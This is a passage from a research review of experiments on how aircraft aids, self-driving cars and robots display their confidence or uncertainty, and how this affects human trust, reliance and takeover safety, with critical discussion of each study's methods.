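Pilots who saw the system's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. According to Price, the group that knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task and more often followed the aid when they shouldn't have, especially under high workload.

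The reversals are perhaps the most interesting of these results. Many studies of advice record only whether a person accepts it, but a pilot can accept advice, see the aircraft respond badly and try the opposite. Reversing in this way is a kind of checking, and in the air it may matter as much as the initial choice. A pilot who has just read a low confidence figure has good reason to expect that the first response may fail.

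McGuirl and Sarter also asked pilots to estimate the aid's accuracy, and the updated group's estimates were closer to the truth. This is slightly odd, because the other group knew the overall figure from the start. Perhaps those pilots stopped believing it after watching the aid make mistakes. An estimate of overall accuracy is an imperfect test of comprehension. Asking pilots during an encounter how likely the current advice was to be right would have been a better test.

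The study therefore provides some evidence on beliefs, actions and results together, which the grid-world experiment does not, and its participants were professionals doing something close to their real job. Both groups had some information about the aid's reliability, so a simple reminder that the aid can fail does not explain the difference between them. However, neither group saw random confidence figures, so a constantly changing display might make pilots more alert whatever values it shows.

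The experiment also tested whether the confidence display took up pilots' attention. Pilots had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and according to Price every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price rightly objects that when every pilot misses the failure, the measure can't reveal a difference between the groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much attention the display took.

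Price's own experiments suggest that the benefit may not carry over to other decisions. She first measured how much attention several display formats took, including numbers, bars, pie charts and faces. She then tested confidence displays on people who were choosing a prescription drug plan with a computer's recommendation. The displays made no difference to trust or performance compared with no display. Price doubts that her participants used the confidence information at all, and suggests that its value may depend on the type of decision. Comparing drug plans already takes a lot of mental effort, so people with little attention to spare may gain little from more information. Her participants also saw feedback after every trial, so they could learn how reliable the computer was without the display.

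### Seven bars and a driver who looks away

Driving researchers mostly study Level 3, or conditional, automation. The car drives itself and the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, but must take over when the car issues a *takeover request*. A confidence display is meant to prepare the driver before the request, or to attract their attention when a request is likely.

Researchers usually judge takeovers by several measures. *Takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals. *Time to collision* is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed, and its lowest value shows how close the driver came to crashing. Strong sideways acceleration indicates an abrupt swerve. Eye trackers record where the driver looked beforehand.

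In 2013 Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator, in snowy conditions. One group saw seven bars in the instrument cluster that showed how able the car was to keep driving itself, and a control group drove without them. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, report that drivers with the bars could look away from the road and do other things for longer, yet took over faster than the control group. The bars seem to have helped people choose when to look away.

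Drivers with the bars also trusted the car less. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) reports that Helldin and colleagues argued this trust was better calibrated. That is plausible for a car struggling in snow, but a lower average doesn't establish it. Suppose the car can handle 60% of snowy stretches without help. Lowering drivers' estimates from 80% to 60% would correct them, but lowering them from 60% to 40% would make drivers too pessimistic. The faster takeovers support the claim of better calibration only indirectly, since a driver who is too pessimistic might also take over quickly.

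Beller and colleagues, also in 2013, found the opposite effect on trust. Their car displayed an uncertain face in unclear situations. Drivers kept a longer time to collision, and they trusted and accepted the automation more. The absence of the face may have reassured drivers the rest of the time, whereas seven bars constantly remind them that the car might fail. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

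### A heartbeat on the dashboard

Kunze and colleagues measured trust repeatedly as conditions changed, which is more informative than a single average. Their 34 participants sat in a mock-up Land Rover for a 20-minute motorway drive at 70 mph. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about a kilometre to about 90 metres. One of two groups saw an uncertainty display, an animated heart with a number that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen also turned red for half a second whenever the number rose. The other group drove through the same fog without the display.

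While the car drove, everyone searched for a target among distracting shapes on a tablet. Near the end, in thick fog, the car came upon a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before impact, which at that speed was about 220 metres away. Another vehicle was passing on the right, so the driver needed to know about both vehicles.

| Measure | Without the display | With the display | Statistically significant? |
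|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | No |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | Yes (*p* = .032) |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | Yes (*p* = .010) |

The display made drivers' takeovers safer, but not clearly quicker. At an unreduced 70 mph, the minimum times to collision correspond to gaps of 87 metres with the display and 51 metres without it. A study that recorded only takeover time would have missed this benefit. People react to a loud alarm in about two seconds whether or not they understand what is happening, and understanding probably matters more for what they do next.

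Other measures suggest that the drivers with the display did understand more. The researchers froze the simulation once without warning, blanked the screens and asked about the traffic. Drivers with the display answered more questions correctly (*p* = .037). Eye tracking over the last 80 seconds before the request also suggests better understanding. When conditions changed from clear to thick fog, drivers with the display increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by about 22 percentage points and cut their time on the tablet by a similar amount. The control group's gaze didn't change significantly, although the fog was just as visible through their windscreen.

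That last result is striking, but the display may not fully explain it. Only the drivers who had the display received an introduction to it, which could have taught them to connect fog with failure. The red flash would also attract attention, as a small alarm does, even if the heart rate carried no information. A control group given the same introduction and shown a heart rate unrelated to the fog would have helped to separate these explanations.

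Kunze and colleagues gave each driver only one takeover to avoid an unrealistic number of failures. This was sensible, but it makes the estimates imprecise. Their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the gain in minimum time to collision, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

### What the trust ratings can show

During the drive, the experimenter asked participants how much they trusted the car to drive safely, as a percentage. This is close to asking for the car's chance of success, so it partly measures comprehension. Ratings fell as visibility worsened when participants had the display, but did not vary with visibility when they didn't. Participants who gave higher ratings solved more search problems, so in this experiment the ratings are also some evidence of reliance.

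Kunze and colleagues conclude that the display helped drivers calibrate their trust, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The drivers' ratings show that they distinguished between levels of uncertainty and that their trust followed the display, as the grid-world participants' choices followed the labels. To show that this trust was calibrated, the researchers would also need to know the correct rating at each level, and a displayed heart rate of 110 has no agreed meaning as a probability. The simulated car also drove through the earlier fog without trouble and failed only once, at a moment the researchers chose.

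That failure came when the displayed uncertainty was at its highest, so the display was accurate when the driver needed it. Real systems sometimes fail while their confidence is high, and a driver who uses the display to decide when to look up is then likely to be looking away. Suppose a driver without a display watches the road 40% of the time in all conditions, while a driver with one watches it 60% of the time when uncertainty is high and 20% when it is low. If nine failures in ten come when uncertainty is high, the driver with the display will be watching during 56% of them, compared with 40% for the driver without. If only half do, both drivers will be watching during 40% of failures. If fewer than half do, the driver with the display will be watching during fewer failures than the driver without. Helldin and colleagues found that drivers with a display looked away more and still took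 over faster, but this benefit depends on the displayed uncertainty being high when the system fails.

### The cost of watching the display

In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, drivers shown the heartbeat display reported significantly more effort than the control group. They spent about 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at the display, and particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. They also solved fewer search problems than the control group, even when uncertainty was at its lowest.

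Less time on the tablet is the intended result in thick fog but a drawback in clear air, because freedom to do other things is the main reason to buy such a car. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep up the effort over longer periods, particularly if the car performs safely. Gerber and colleagues add that people might turn such a display off.

The search task may also have made the display look more effective than it would be on a real journey, because participants were doing it on the researchers' instructions and few people would find it hard to abandon. Gerber and colleagues used entertaining videos instead, with 215 participants in a driving simulator. The video appeared on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road. One group saw only the video. A second also saw coloured bars beside it that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty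 rose. For a third, a message to check the environment replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

When people watched the video, their monitoring was worse with the bars alone than with no uncertainty display. Interruptions made them alternate between the video and the road, especially when the bars gave advance warning. The poor result for the bars seriously qualifies the earlier findings, since the bars followed recommendations from earlier research and borrowed an idea from Helldin and colleagues' design. It seems that drivers may watch a film instead of a confidence display, at least if they are free to ignore the display. The interruptions avoid this problem because the car acts on its own uncertainty instead of leaving the response entirely to the driver. However, the analysis concerned gaze and usability,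 so it doesn't establish that the interruptions made takeovers safer.

### Earlier alerts, moving lights and explanations

Newer studies only partly support the early results, mostly because they tested somewhat different things. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, ran an online simulation with 60 participants. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze who led the heartbeat study.) In some scenarios, an alert about the car's uncertainty came before the takeover request. Participants rated these scenarios higher for notice time, preparedness and the effectiveness of the alerts, and better understood why the request had come. The alert made switching tasks only modestly easier.

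These results agree with the earlier finding that advance notice of uncertainty prepares people, but they rest largely on participants' own ratings. People who feel prepared may still fail to steer safely around a stopped car. Any early warning also gives people more time, so a plain "get ready" might have received similar ratings. To test whether information about uncertainty adds anything, researchers would have to compare it with a plain alert given equally early.

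Other designers have tried to reduce the need to read a display. *Designing transparency for automated driving* tested ambient light as a way to convey a car's uncertainty to 54 participants in a simulator. The light was constant, blinked, or slowly brightened and dimmed in a "breathing" pattern, and some participants also received explanations. Breathing light and explanations both made drivers more aware of potential risks, but only the explanations significantly shortened takeover time.

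*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust*, a dataset published in August 2026 from a larger simulator study, compares a basic interface with an explanatory one in planned and unplanned takeovers, with 64 participants. The explanatory interface did not significantly reduce takeover time in either kind of takeover. The study tested explanations and not uncertainty as such, so it doesn't contradict the heartbeat study, where takeover time also hardly changed and the improvement was in the distance drivers kept from the obstacle.

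## Robots that update their reports during a task or report after a failure

Someone driving a robot from a distance, like the driver of a partly automated car, has to notice when the machine's reliability changes during the job and decide whether to take over. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied this with a real robot whose reliability dropped at set times. Only some operators saw an indicator of the robot's confidence.

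### A confidence indicator for a robot that sometimes fails

The operators had to keep the robot on the correct path, avoid hitting objects and finish as quickly as possible, while also doing secondary tasks. Their pay depended on how well they did all of this. They could switch between control modes that gave the robot more or less autonomy. The robot's reliability dropped early in some runs and in the middle or late in others.

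Operators also reported their trust in the robot during the run, as one of their secondary tasks. A questionnaire given only at the end can miss the effect of an early failure. Suppose an operator rates her trust ten times on a ten-point scale. The robot fails after the first rating, so her trust falls from 8 to 4, then climbs by half a point each time until it is back at 8. With another robot, her trust stays at 8 for eight ratings, then drops to 4 and ends at 4.5. The robot that failed early would score higher on a final questionnaire, by 8 to 4.5, even though her average trust in it over the run was lower, at 6.2 compared with 7.25. Yanco, who co-wrote the study, reports in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones.

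According to Yanco's slides, operators who saw the confidence indicator were better at choosing when to let the robot drive, but they switched modes more often and had a higher workload. As in the grid-world study, the robot's report seems to have changed reliance, but self-reported trust was no different.

The comparison is weak, though, because only 12 operators worked without the indicator and 16 with it. Eight of the 16 had a "semantic" version and eight a "non-semantic" one. Groups this small give a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is roughly the gap between good and degraded robots in the grid world. The study could easily have missed a smaller but still useful effect.

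The groups also differed in age, with operators averaging 37 without the indicator and 22 with it. Younger people may be quicker to switch modes and better at judging when to do so, perhaps because they have played more video games. Age less obviously explains the higher workload of the group with the indicator, so using the indicator probably took some effort.

A summary of the wider research project on the grants website Grantome also reports that feedback about the robot's status increases workload, but it differs on trust, stating that such feedback "can improve trust". That may refer to another experiment in the project. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), the team's previous study, suggests one reason why an indicator might not change trust. Participants' trust in that study depended more on their own actions than on the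 robot's performance. An operator who has just steered into a box may rate the robot lower, whatever its indicator showed.

The number of times an operator switches control should be compared with the robot's actual reliability at the time, because more switching can be good or bad. If the robot has one unreliable period, the ideal operator switches twice, taking over when it starts and handing back control when it ends. Fewer switches would mean that she had missed a change in reliability, and many more would suggest that she was reacting to every small fluctuation in the indicator.

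Yanco concludes that a robot should give feedback only when it is failing. This is a sensible way to reduce workload, and similar to the uncertain face that Beller and colleagues showed drivers only in unclear situations. But Yanco's experiment didn't compare failure-only feedback with continuous feedback, and silence will mislead users if the robot doesn't detect the failure.

### Why a before-task report goes stale

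A report given only at the start of one of these runs would have been out of date as soon as the robot's reliability changed. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes the same problem in search and rescue. After a robot sets off through a damaged building, falling debris blocks a route that was clear when the robot assessed its chances of success.

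The original report may have been correct when the robot made it. Suppose a robot goes on 100 missions, and debris blocks the route in 20 of them. The robot can't tell in advance which 20, so it reports an 80% chance of success before every mission, which is perfectly calibrated. Halfway through each mission, it has either met debris or passed the point where it could. Its chance of finishing alone is now zero in the 20 blocked missions and 100% in the other 80, so 80% is no longer right for any of them.

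Failing to update the report costs money. The delivery described earlier is worth $100 if it arrives, and the alternative yields $50. A person who sees only the 80% figure should leave the robot in control every time, which earns $8,000 over the 100 missions. If the robot reports each time debris blocks its way, while a person can still step in for the usual $50, those 20 reports raise the total to $9,000.

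Reports can also become too pessimistic. A robot may predict poor performance because of rough ground that someone clears before it arrives. An operator who still remembers the low estimate will then waste time driving by hand.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the full assessment every few seconds, but this can take too much computing. In Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's simulations, one reassessment took 46 seconds on average, for a drive that the robot was supposed to finish in 60 seconds. Comparing the robot's actual position with its predicted position took 0.003 seconds. Their method runs this quick check continuously and repeats the full assessment only when the position is unexpected.

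### Reassessing only after a surprise

The method needs a *world model*, which here is a detailed simulator containing a copy of the robot and every obstacle that it knows about. It works as follows:

1. Before setting off, the robot simulates the drive ten times. It computes its confidence of reaching the goal within the time limit, using a version of the outcome assessment from the grid-world study, and reports the result.
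2. It saves the positions that the simulations predict for each moment of the drive.
3. Once a second during the real drive, it compares its actual position with the predicted ones.
4. It turns the comparison into a *surprise index* from 0 to 1, where 0 is the most surprising. The index is the total probability, according to the model, of all outcomes less likely than the one observed.
5. If the index falls below a threshold chosen by the designer, the robot simulates the rest of the drive from where it is now, including any obstacles it has seen since it left. It reports its new confidence and saves the new predictions.
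6. If the index stays above the threshold, the old report stands.

The robot computes an index for each coordinate of its position and uses the lowest. Suppose its predicted position along a corridor is normally distributed, with a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is half a metre behind, the index is 0.62, which is the predicted probability of being at least that far off in either direction. At 1 metre behind, the index is 0.32, and at 2 metres it is just under 0.05. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot reassesses itself once it is about 2 metres off.

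The old confidence stays on the screen until the robot's position becomes surprising and the new simulations finish, even if the robot saw an obstacle at once and added it to the world model. A robot that should move at 0.2 metres per second, but has stopped in front of a box, takes about ten seconds to fall 2 metres behind its expected position. The method would respond sooner if it also monitored new obstacles.

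False alarms limit how sensitive the trigger can be. Even with a perfect model, the index for one coordinate falls below 0.05 by chance in one check out of 20. With three independent coordinates, at least one does so in about 14% of checks, or eight or nine times a minute. The robot could not keep up if each alarm started a 46-second calculation. In their simulations of different thresholds, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir imposed a minimum spread of 1 metre on the predictions, because when predictions are too narrow, even normal deviations trigger alarms. With this minimum, a robot that normally stays within a few centimetres of its route causes very few false alarms, but it also has to stray further before it reports.

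Unexpectedly good progress also triggers a reassessment, so a robot that is far ahead of schedule may then report higher confidence. Unlike a simple alarm, the method distinguishes between whether something unexpected has happened and whether it affects the robot's chances of success. For example, a wheel slipping on gravel may be surprising but harmless if there is plenty of time left.

### What the published tests covered

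Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir first tested the quick check in simulation. The robot drove over rough ground that its model included, over the same ground when its model did not include it, or along a route with an unexpected wall. They repeated the test with a real wheeled robot, using sandbags and a cardboard box, with 20 drives per condition in both settings. The surprise index was significantly lower, indicating more surprise, when the robot met something that its model didn't include. Sandbags that the model included did not make the drive surprising.

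They then varied the threshold across 140 simulated drives. Higher thresholds led to more reassessments, which made the reported confidence more accurate (a correlation of −0.75 between threshold and error) but took more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). At a threshold of 0, the robot gave only its before-task report, and at 1 it reassessed itself at almost every step.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir measured the accuracy of the occasional reports by comparing them with what the same robot would have reported if it had reassessed itself at every step. This shows how much information is lost by reassessing less often, but not whether the reports are well calibrated. If the simulator overestimates how well the robot can cross gravel, both sets of reports will share the error.

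The only human evidence in the paper is a demonstration of ten drives, in which the first author played the supervisor. Each time, a box appeared in the real robot's path. The robot stopped, reassessed itself and reported "very bad confidence" of reaching the goal within 100 seconds. After the supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control, the robot reassessed itself and reported "very good confidence". He let it drive the rest of the way, and it reached the goal.

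This shows that the parts work together on a real machine, but not that the reports improved anyone's decisions. The supervisor had helped to design the system, knew what each label meant and presumably knew that a box was coming. He also had video from the robot's camera. A person who sees a box filling the picture and a robot standing still would probably take over without any report, and might do so sooner, since the report arrives only after the calculation has finished. The labels also differed slightly in meaning from those in the earlier scheme. "Very good" now started at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the equivalent point for the grid-world robots was about 0.88, so an experienced user of the earlier system could have taken the label to mean a higher score than it did.

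The paper calls for full studies with human participants. The group's 21-person study with a live exploring robot, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, could supply some of that evidence. It was designed to test whether such updates help people divide their attention between the robot and other work. This matters because the main benefit of an updating report may be that people can safely ignore the robot until it alerts them. But the project page has no results, only a note that more information "will be posted shortly", and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025), in *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*, describe related work at the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base in Utah, but the project page does not connect that paper with the 21 participants.

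*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, 2025) applies the self-assessment method to an uncrewed aircraft and reports that it can detect changes in the aircraft's ability to meet its mission goals. These results are also computational. The article discusses how the information could "be easily communicated to human partners", but this still needs to be tested with people.

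*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) concerns information about a robot's situation more than its confidence, but its measures would suit a test of updating reports well. They include how long people took to react to a change, how often they switched between levels of autonomy, the share of the task they drove by hand, and their speed and accuracy on a parallel task. Reaction time would show whether an update arrived soon enough to be useful, and the parallel task would show whether people could spare attention from the robot. The number of victims found in the simulated rescue would show whether the updates improved results.

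### After a failure, which robot do people prefer?

After a robot fails, its report can still affect whether people ask it to try again, give it an easier job or fix the fault. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024) built a robot that uses its failures to revise its estimates for other tasks.

The robot stores success rates for each of its actions under several conditions, such as normal operation, a jammed gripper and a loss of motor power. It multiplies the rates for the steps of a plan to get the plan's chance of success, so four steps at 99% each give about 96%. After each action, it compares its recent successes and failures with the stored rates and picks the condition that fits best. If closing the gripper suddenly fails, the robot switches to the success rates for a jammed gripper.

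In one of their demonstrations, the robot lowers its estimates only after it has tried to act and failed. It first reports a 96% chance of fetching part of a gearbox. A researcher then cuts power to the motors without telling it. When asked about driving to a screw, the robot still reports a 100% chance, because it hasn't tried to move and has no evidence of a fault. It then fails to move its arm and fails to grab a container. When the researcher asks again about the gearbox part, the robot uses those failures to report a 0% chance, though it has not attempted that task since the power went off.

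Thierauf and colleagues showed videos to 20 people online to find out whether they liked such a robot. The participants first watched a researcher fit a bracket that stopped the robot's gripper from closing. They then watched five versions of the robot respond to an instruction to pick up a container called a caddy, and rated each version on a six-question trust scale from 1 to 7.

| Robot | Response to the instruction | Did it lift the caddy? | Average trust |
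|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tries, fails and says nothing about it | No | 2.33 |
| B | Tries, fails and says that it cannot pick up the caddy | No | 2.73 |
| C | As B, but adds that its gripper is jammed | No | 3.82 |
| D | Says beforehand that it doesn't think it can pick things up; scoops the caddy when told to | Yes | 4.01 |
| E | Says that it cannot pick up the caddy but can scoop it, and does so | Yes | 4.53 |

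Participants trusted C, D and E significantly more than A and B, and ranked E first for ease of operation, proactivity, interaction and understanding. Thierauf and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots with their self-assessment system, and the rankings support this for people watching videos.

Comparing B with C is more informative because both robots fail in the same way and differ only in their reports. Admitting the failure without a reason did not significantly change trust, but adding the reason raised it by about a point. C's rating did not differ significantly from those of D and E, which completed the task, although 20 people are too few to rule out a real difference. Comparisons between the robots that failed and those that succeeded are less informative about reports, since people would prefer a robot that lifts the caddy regardless of what it reports.

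It is doubtful whether people *should* have trusted C more than B. If the gripper stays jammed, both robots will fail at the next caddy too, and a user who gives C another try because of its explanation is over-relying on it. But C is more useful than B if the user can remove the bracket, because its report identifies what to fix. One participant said the explanation might make the robot easier to troubleshoot. A trust scale can't show whether people rated C higher because they over-relied on it or because they thought it would be easier to fix.

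The study also couldn't test whether people learned anything from C's explanation, because they had already watched the researcher fit the bracket and knew why the gripper wouldn't close. C may have earned its rating by showing that it had detected the cause too. Robot A always came first, which may partly explain its low rating.

The trust questions came from a scale of people's intention to rely on a robot. Participants didn't have to give a robot a job, and they lost nothing if it failed. A simple addition would have been to ask them, after each video, how likely the robot was to pick up the next object, first with the bracket on and then with it off. The right answers would be the same for robots B and C, so any difference between participants' answers for the two robots would show that the explanation had changed their beliefs, for better or worse.

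### Whether an explanation helps someone find the fix

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), Das, Banerjee and Chernova tested whether explanations of a household robot's failure helped people without robotics training correctly identify what had gone wrong and how to fix it. The most helpful explanations described the context of the failure and the actions the robot had already completed.

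A robot that reports which steps it completed before failing helps the user narrow down the cause. If it says only "I could not pick up the cup", the user has to guess whether the cup is out of reach, hidden behind a box or too heavy. If it adds that it found the cup but couldn't reach it because a box was in the way, the user can rule out a vision problem and move the box.

Choosing the right fix is better evidence that someone understood a robot's explanation than a high trust rating is. People can like an explanation without understanding it, but they will rarely choose the right fix repeatedly by luck. But in a real kitchen, the user also has to decide whether the repair is worth the effort and then carry it out. A person can also pick the right fix for one failure without learning how likely the robot is to succeed at the next job.

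The measure also depends on the robot's diagnosis being right. Thierauf and colleagues' robot chooses the stored condition that best matches its recent failures, so it could misdiagnose a similar new fault as a jammed gripper. Even a user who understood the message would then waste time on the gripper. Researchers could measure this risk by giving some participants a plausible but wrong diagnosis and recording how long they take to abandon it.

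## Robots that add reasons to their confidence

A robot's explanation can help with the repair after a failure, but it might prevent the failure if the person hears it before acting. She can compare the robot's reasons with what she already knows and decide whether to follow its advice this time. Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), tested whether such reasons help people notice when a robot is wrong, and whether they work better than a confidence figure.

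### A scout robot with a faulty camera

Participants searched a simulated town of eight buildings with a robot that scouted ahead. The robot had a camera for spotting gunmen, a microphone, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. After scanning each building, the robot told the participant whether it was safe, and the participant chose whether to put on protective gear before entering. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died, and the team had to search the whole town again.

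Half of the robot's six versions were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally called a dangerous building safe. Each version gave one of three kinds of message:

- *No explanation.* "I have finished surveying the doctor's office. I think the place is safe." The participant learns what the robot recommends, but has no way to tell a strong recommendation from a weak one.
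- *Confidence level.* The robot adds a sentence such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The participant can infer how likely the recommendation is to be wrong, but not why.
- *Sensor observations.* The robot reports that its sensor found no weapons, that its camera found no gunmen, and that "my microphone picked up a friendly conversation." All three agree, so the participant has little reason to doubt the robot. If the microphone had picked up hostile talk while the camera found nobody, she could suspect the camera.

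The software generated these messages from the robot's decision model, which keeps a probability for each hidden danger and updates it with every sensor reading. The robot's confidence fell when the faulty camera disagreed with the other sensors, so both kinds of explanation contained a clue to its mistakes.

Participants need the robot's confidence figure, not just the word "safe", to work out whether the gear is worth wearing, because wearing it unnecessarily wastes much less time than dying without it. Suppose that dying loses the team five minutes on average and putting on the gear takes one minute. The gear is then worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above one in five. If the robot calls a building safe with 78% confidence, the chance of danger is 22%, so the participant should put on the gear even though the robot is probably right.

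### Which messages helped people overrule the robot

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 140 with complete data. Each person did three missions with one version of the robot. With the robot that was always right, the explanations made no significant difference to any measure. With the faulty robot, they made a large one:

| Measure (faulty robot only) | No explanation | Confidence level | Sensor observations |
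|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |

Both kinds of explanation did better than no explanation in every row except the first, where the differences were not significant. The two kinds did not differ significantly from each other.

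Compliance, the share of recommendations that people followed, includes both appropriate reliance and over-reliance. Wang and colleagues don't report the two separately, but their figures allow an estimate. They put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. People decided correctly when they followed a right recommendation or rejected a wrong one, so subtracting compliance from the rate of correct decisions gives the wrong recommendations rejected minus the wrong ones followed. In the confidence group, this difference is 91.9 − 84.6 = 7.3 percentage points. Wrong recommendations, whether rejected or followed, total 16.7 points, so people rejected wrong advice in (16.7 + 7.3)/2 = 12 of every 100 decisions, or about 72% of the robot's errors.

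| Estimate (faulty robot only) | No explanation | Confidence level | Sensor observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 43% | 72% | 66% |

These estimates assume that every group met the same share of errors, which is only roughly true because people who died had to repeat buildings. But it is clear enough that explanations made people more willing to follow the robot when it was right and less willing when it was wrong, so they discriminated better between the two. The study had no control with random messages, but this result makes one less necessary. A message without information could make people more obedient or more suspicious in general, which would improve one row of the table and worsen the other.

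People who got no explanation made the correct decision 72% of the time, but would have done so about 83% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Many of them were probably putting on gear in safe buildings after the robot had got them killed. This was scored as a mistake, though it may have been sensible when another death meant starting again.

The confidence figure may also be a drawback when the robot is very good. Participants followed the perfect robot's recommendations 93.4% of the time when it gave no explanation and 87.8% of the time when it gave a confidence level. The difference was not significant, so it may be due to chance. But a robot that is always right and reports 78% confidence is underconfident, and people who act on that figure will put on gear they don't need.

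### Trust in a robot that has not improved

Explanations nearly closed the gap in trust between the two robots. Without them, participants rated the perfect robot's ability at 6.39 and the faulty one's at 4.31. With confidence levels, the ratings were 6.18 and 6.15, although the faulty robot's camera had not improved.

Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. This is plausible, since participants also rejected many more of its errors. A robot that is sometimes wrong but gives a warning can be nearly as useful as one that is always right, but only if somebody heeds the warning, so the trust ratings would be a poor guide for choosing a robot to send out alone.

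The ratings of understanding are harder to defend. People who saw a confidence level felt that they understood the robot's decision-making, although they could not have learned from a percentage how the robot reached its decision or that its camera was broken. Wang and colleagues find this concerning and acknowledge that they measured only whether people *felt* they understood. They propose a better test, in which participants choose between a chemical suit and body armour. Someone who understands that the camera misses gunmen will choose the armour.

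It is also unclear which explanation made people feel better informed. In the combined results for both robots, confidence levels have the higher rating, 5.96 to 5.52. But their ratings for the individual robots are 5.51 and 5.53, which cannot average 5.96, so the two columns are probably swapped in the combined results.

### Goals, reasons, projections and uncertainty

In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded the scout robot study, proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a more general scheme for deciding what a robot should show its user. An "agent" here is software that pursues goals with some independence, with or without a robot body. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments based on the model.

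The model's three levels correspond to perception, comprehension and projection, the same stages that Norton and colleagues use to describe how a person understands a report. The examples below come from displays in which the agent plans missions for unmanned vehicles. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence department, describes these displays (Bhaskara, 2017).

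| Level | What the interface adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | The agent's current state, goals and plan | The agent proposes a search of one sector |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it chose the plan, and what limits it | One aircraft is the fastest available |
| 3. Projections | What it expects to happen, and the chance of success | That aircraft should arrive first |
| Uncertainty (part of level 3) | What it doesn't know, and what it has assumed | The search may take a long time, but the agent assumes a short one |

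In the model, uncertainty belongs to the third level, but experimenters often add it as a separate last step. A competency report also fits the third level, since it gives the chance of success and the agent's limitations. The levels don't have to build on one another. Bhaskara notes that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

Most experiments nevertheless add the levels cumulatively, so anyone who sees the uncertainty also sees the reasons. These experiments can test whether uncertainty adds something to reasons, but not how well it works alone. Wang and colleagues tested confidence and observations separately, but had no group that saw both. Neither kind of study directly measures the effect of adding reasons to a confidence figure, so it has to be inferred from both.

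### A display that people used only in part

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early test of the model at the laboratory. Three groups of 15 students watched a small simulated vehicle travel with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about it. The first group saw icons for the condition of the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map that marked shelling, radio jamming and rough ground, which explained why the vehicle's condition changed. The third group saw all of this plus predicted conditions, and the opacity of the zones varied with how certain they were.

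The second and third groups were much better at answering questions such as why a resource had fallen, but only because the first group's display didn't show the answer. Boyce and colleagues were right to leave these questions out of the main comparison. On the questions that everyone could answer, the three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%, and no two groups differed significantly. Reported workload didn't differ significantly either. On one of the trust questionnaires, ratings rose during the experiment only in the group that saw reasons without predictions, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale with a maximum of 77.

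The answers to a question at the end were perhaps more informative. When the researchers asked which parts of the display people had found useful, 12 of the 15 in the third group named the icons for current condition, and nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty. Most of them seem to have used the fullest display much as the first group used the plainest one. However, participants only watched and answered questions, so they had no decisions to make that knowing the uncertainty could improve. Boyce and colleagues regard the study as a pilot, mainly because the groups were small.

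In a later experiment, *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), each participant used four versions of the display. According to Chen and colleagues, people explained the vehicle's actions and predicted its next state better when they saw projections as well as reasons. They also trusted the vehicle most with this display. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between versions.

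### When the person knows something the agent does not

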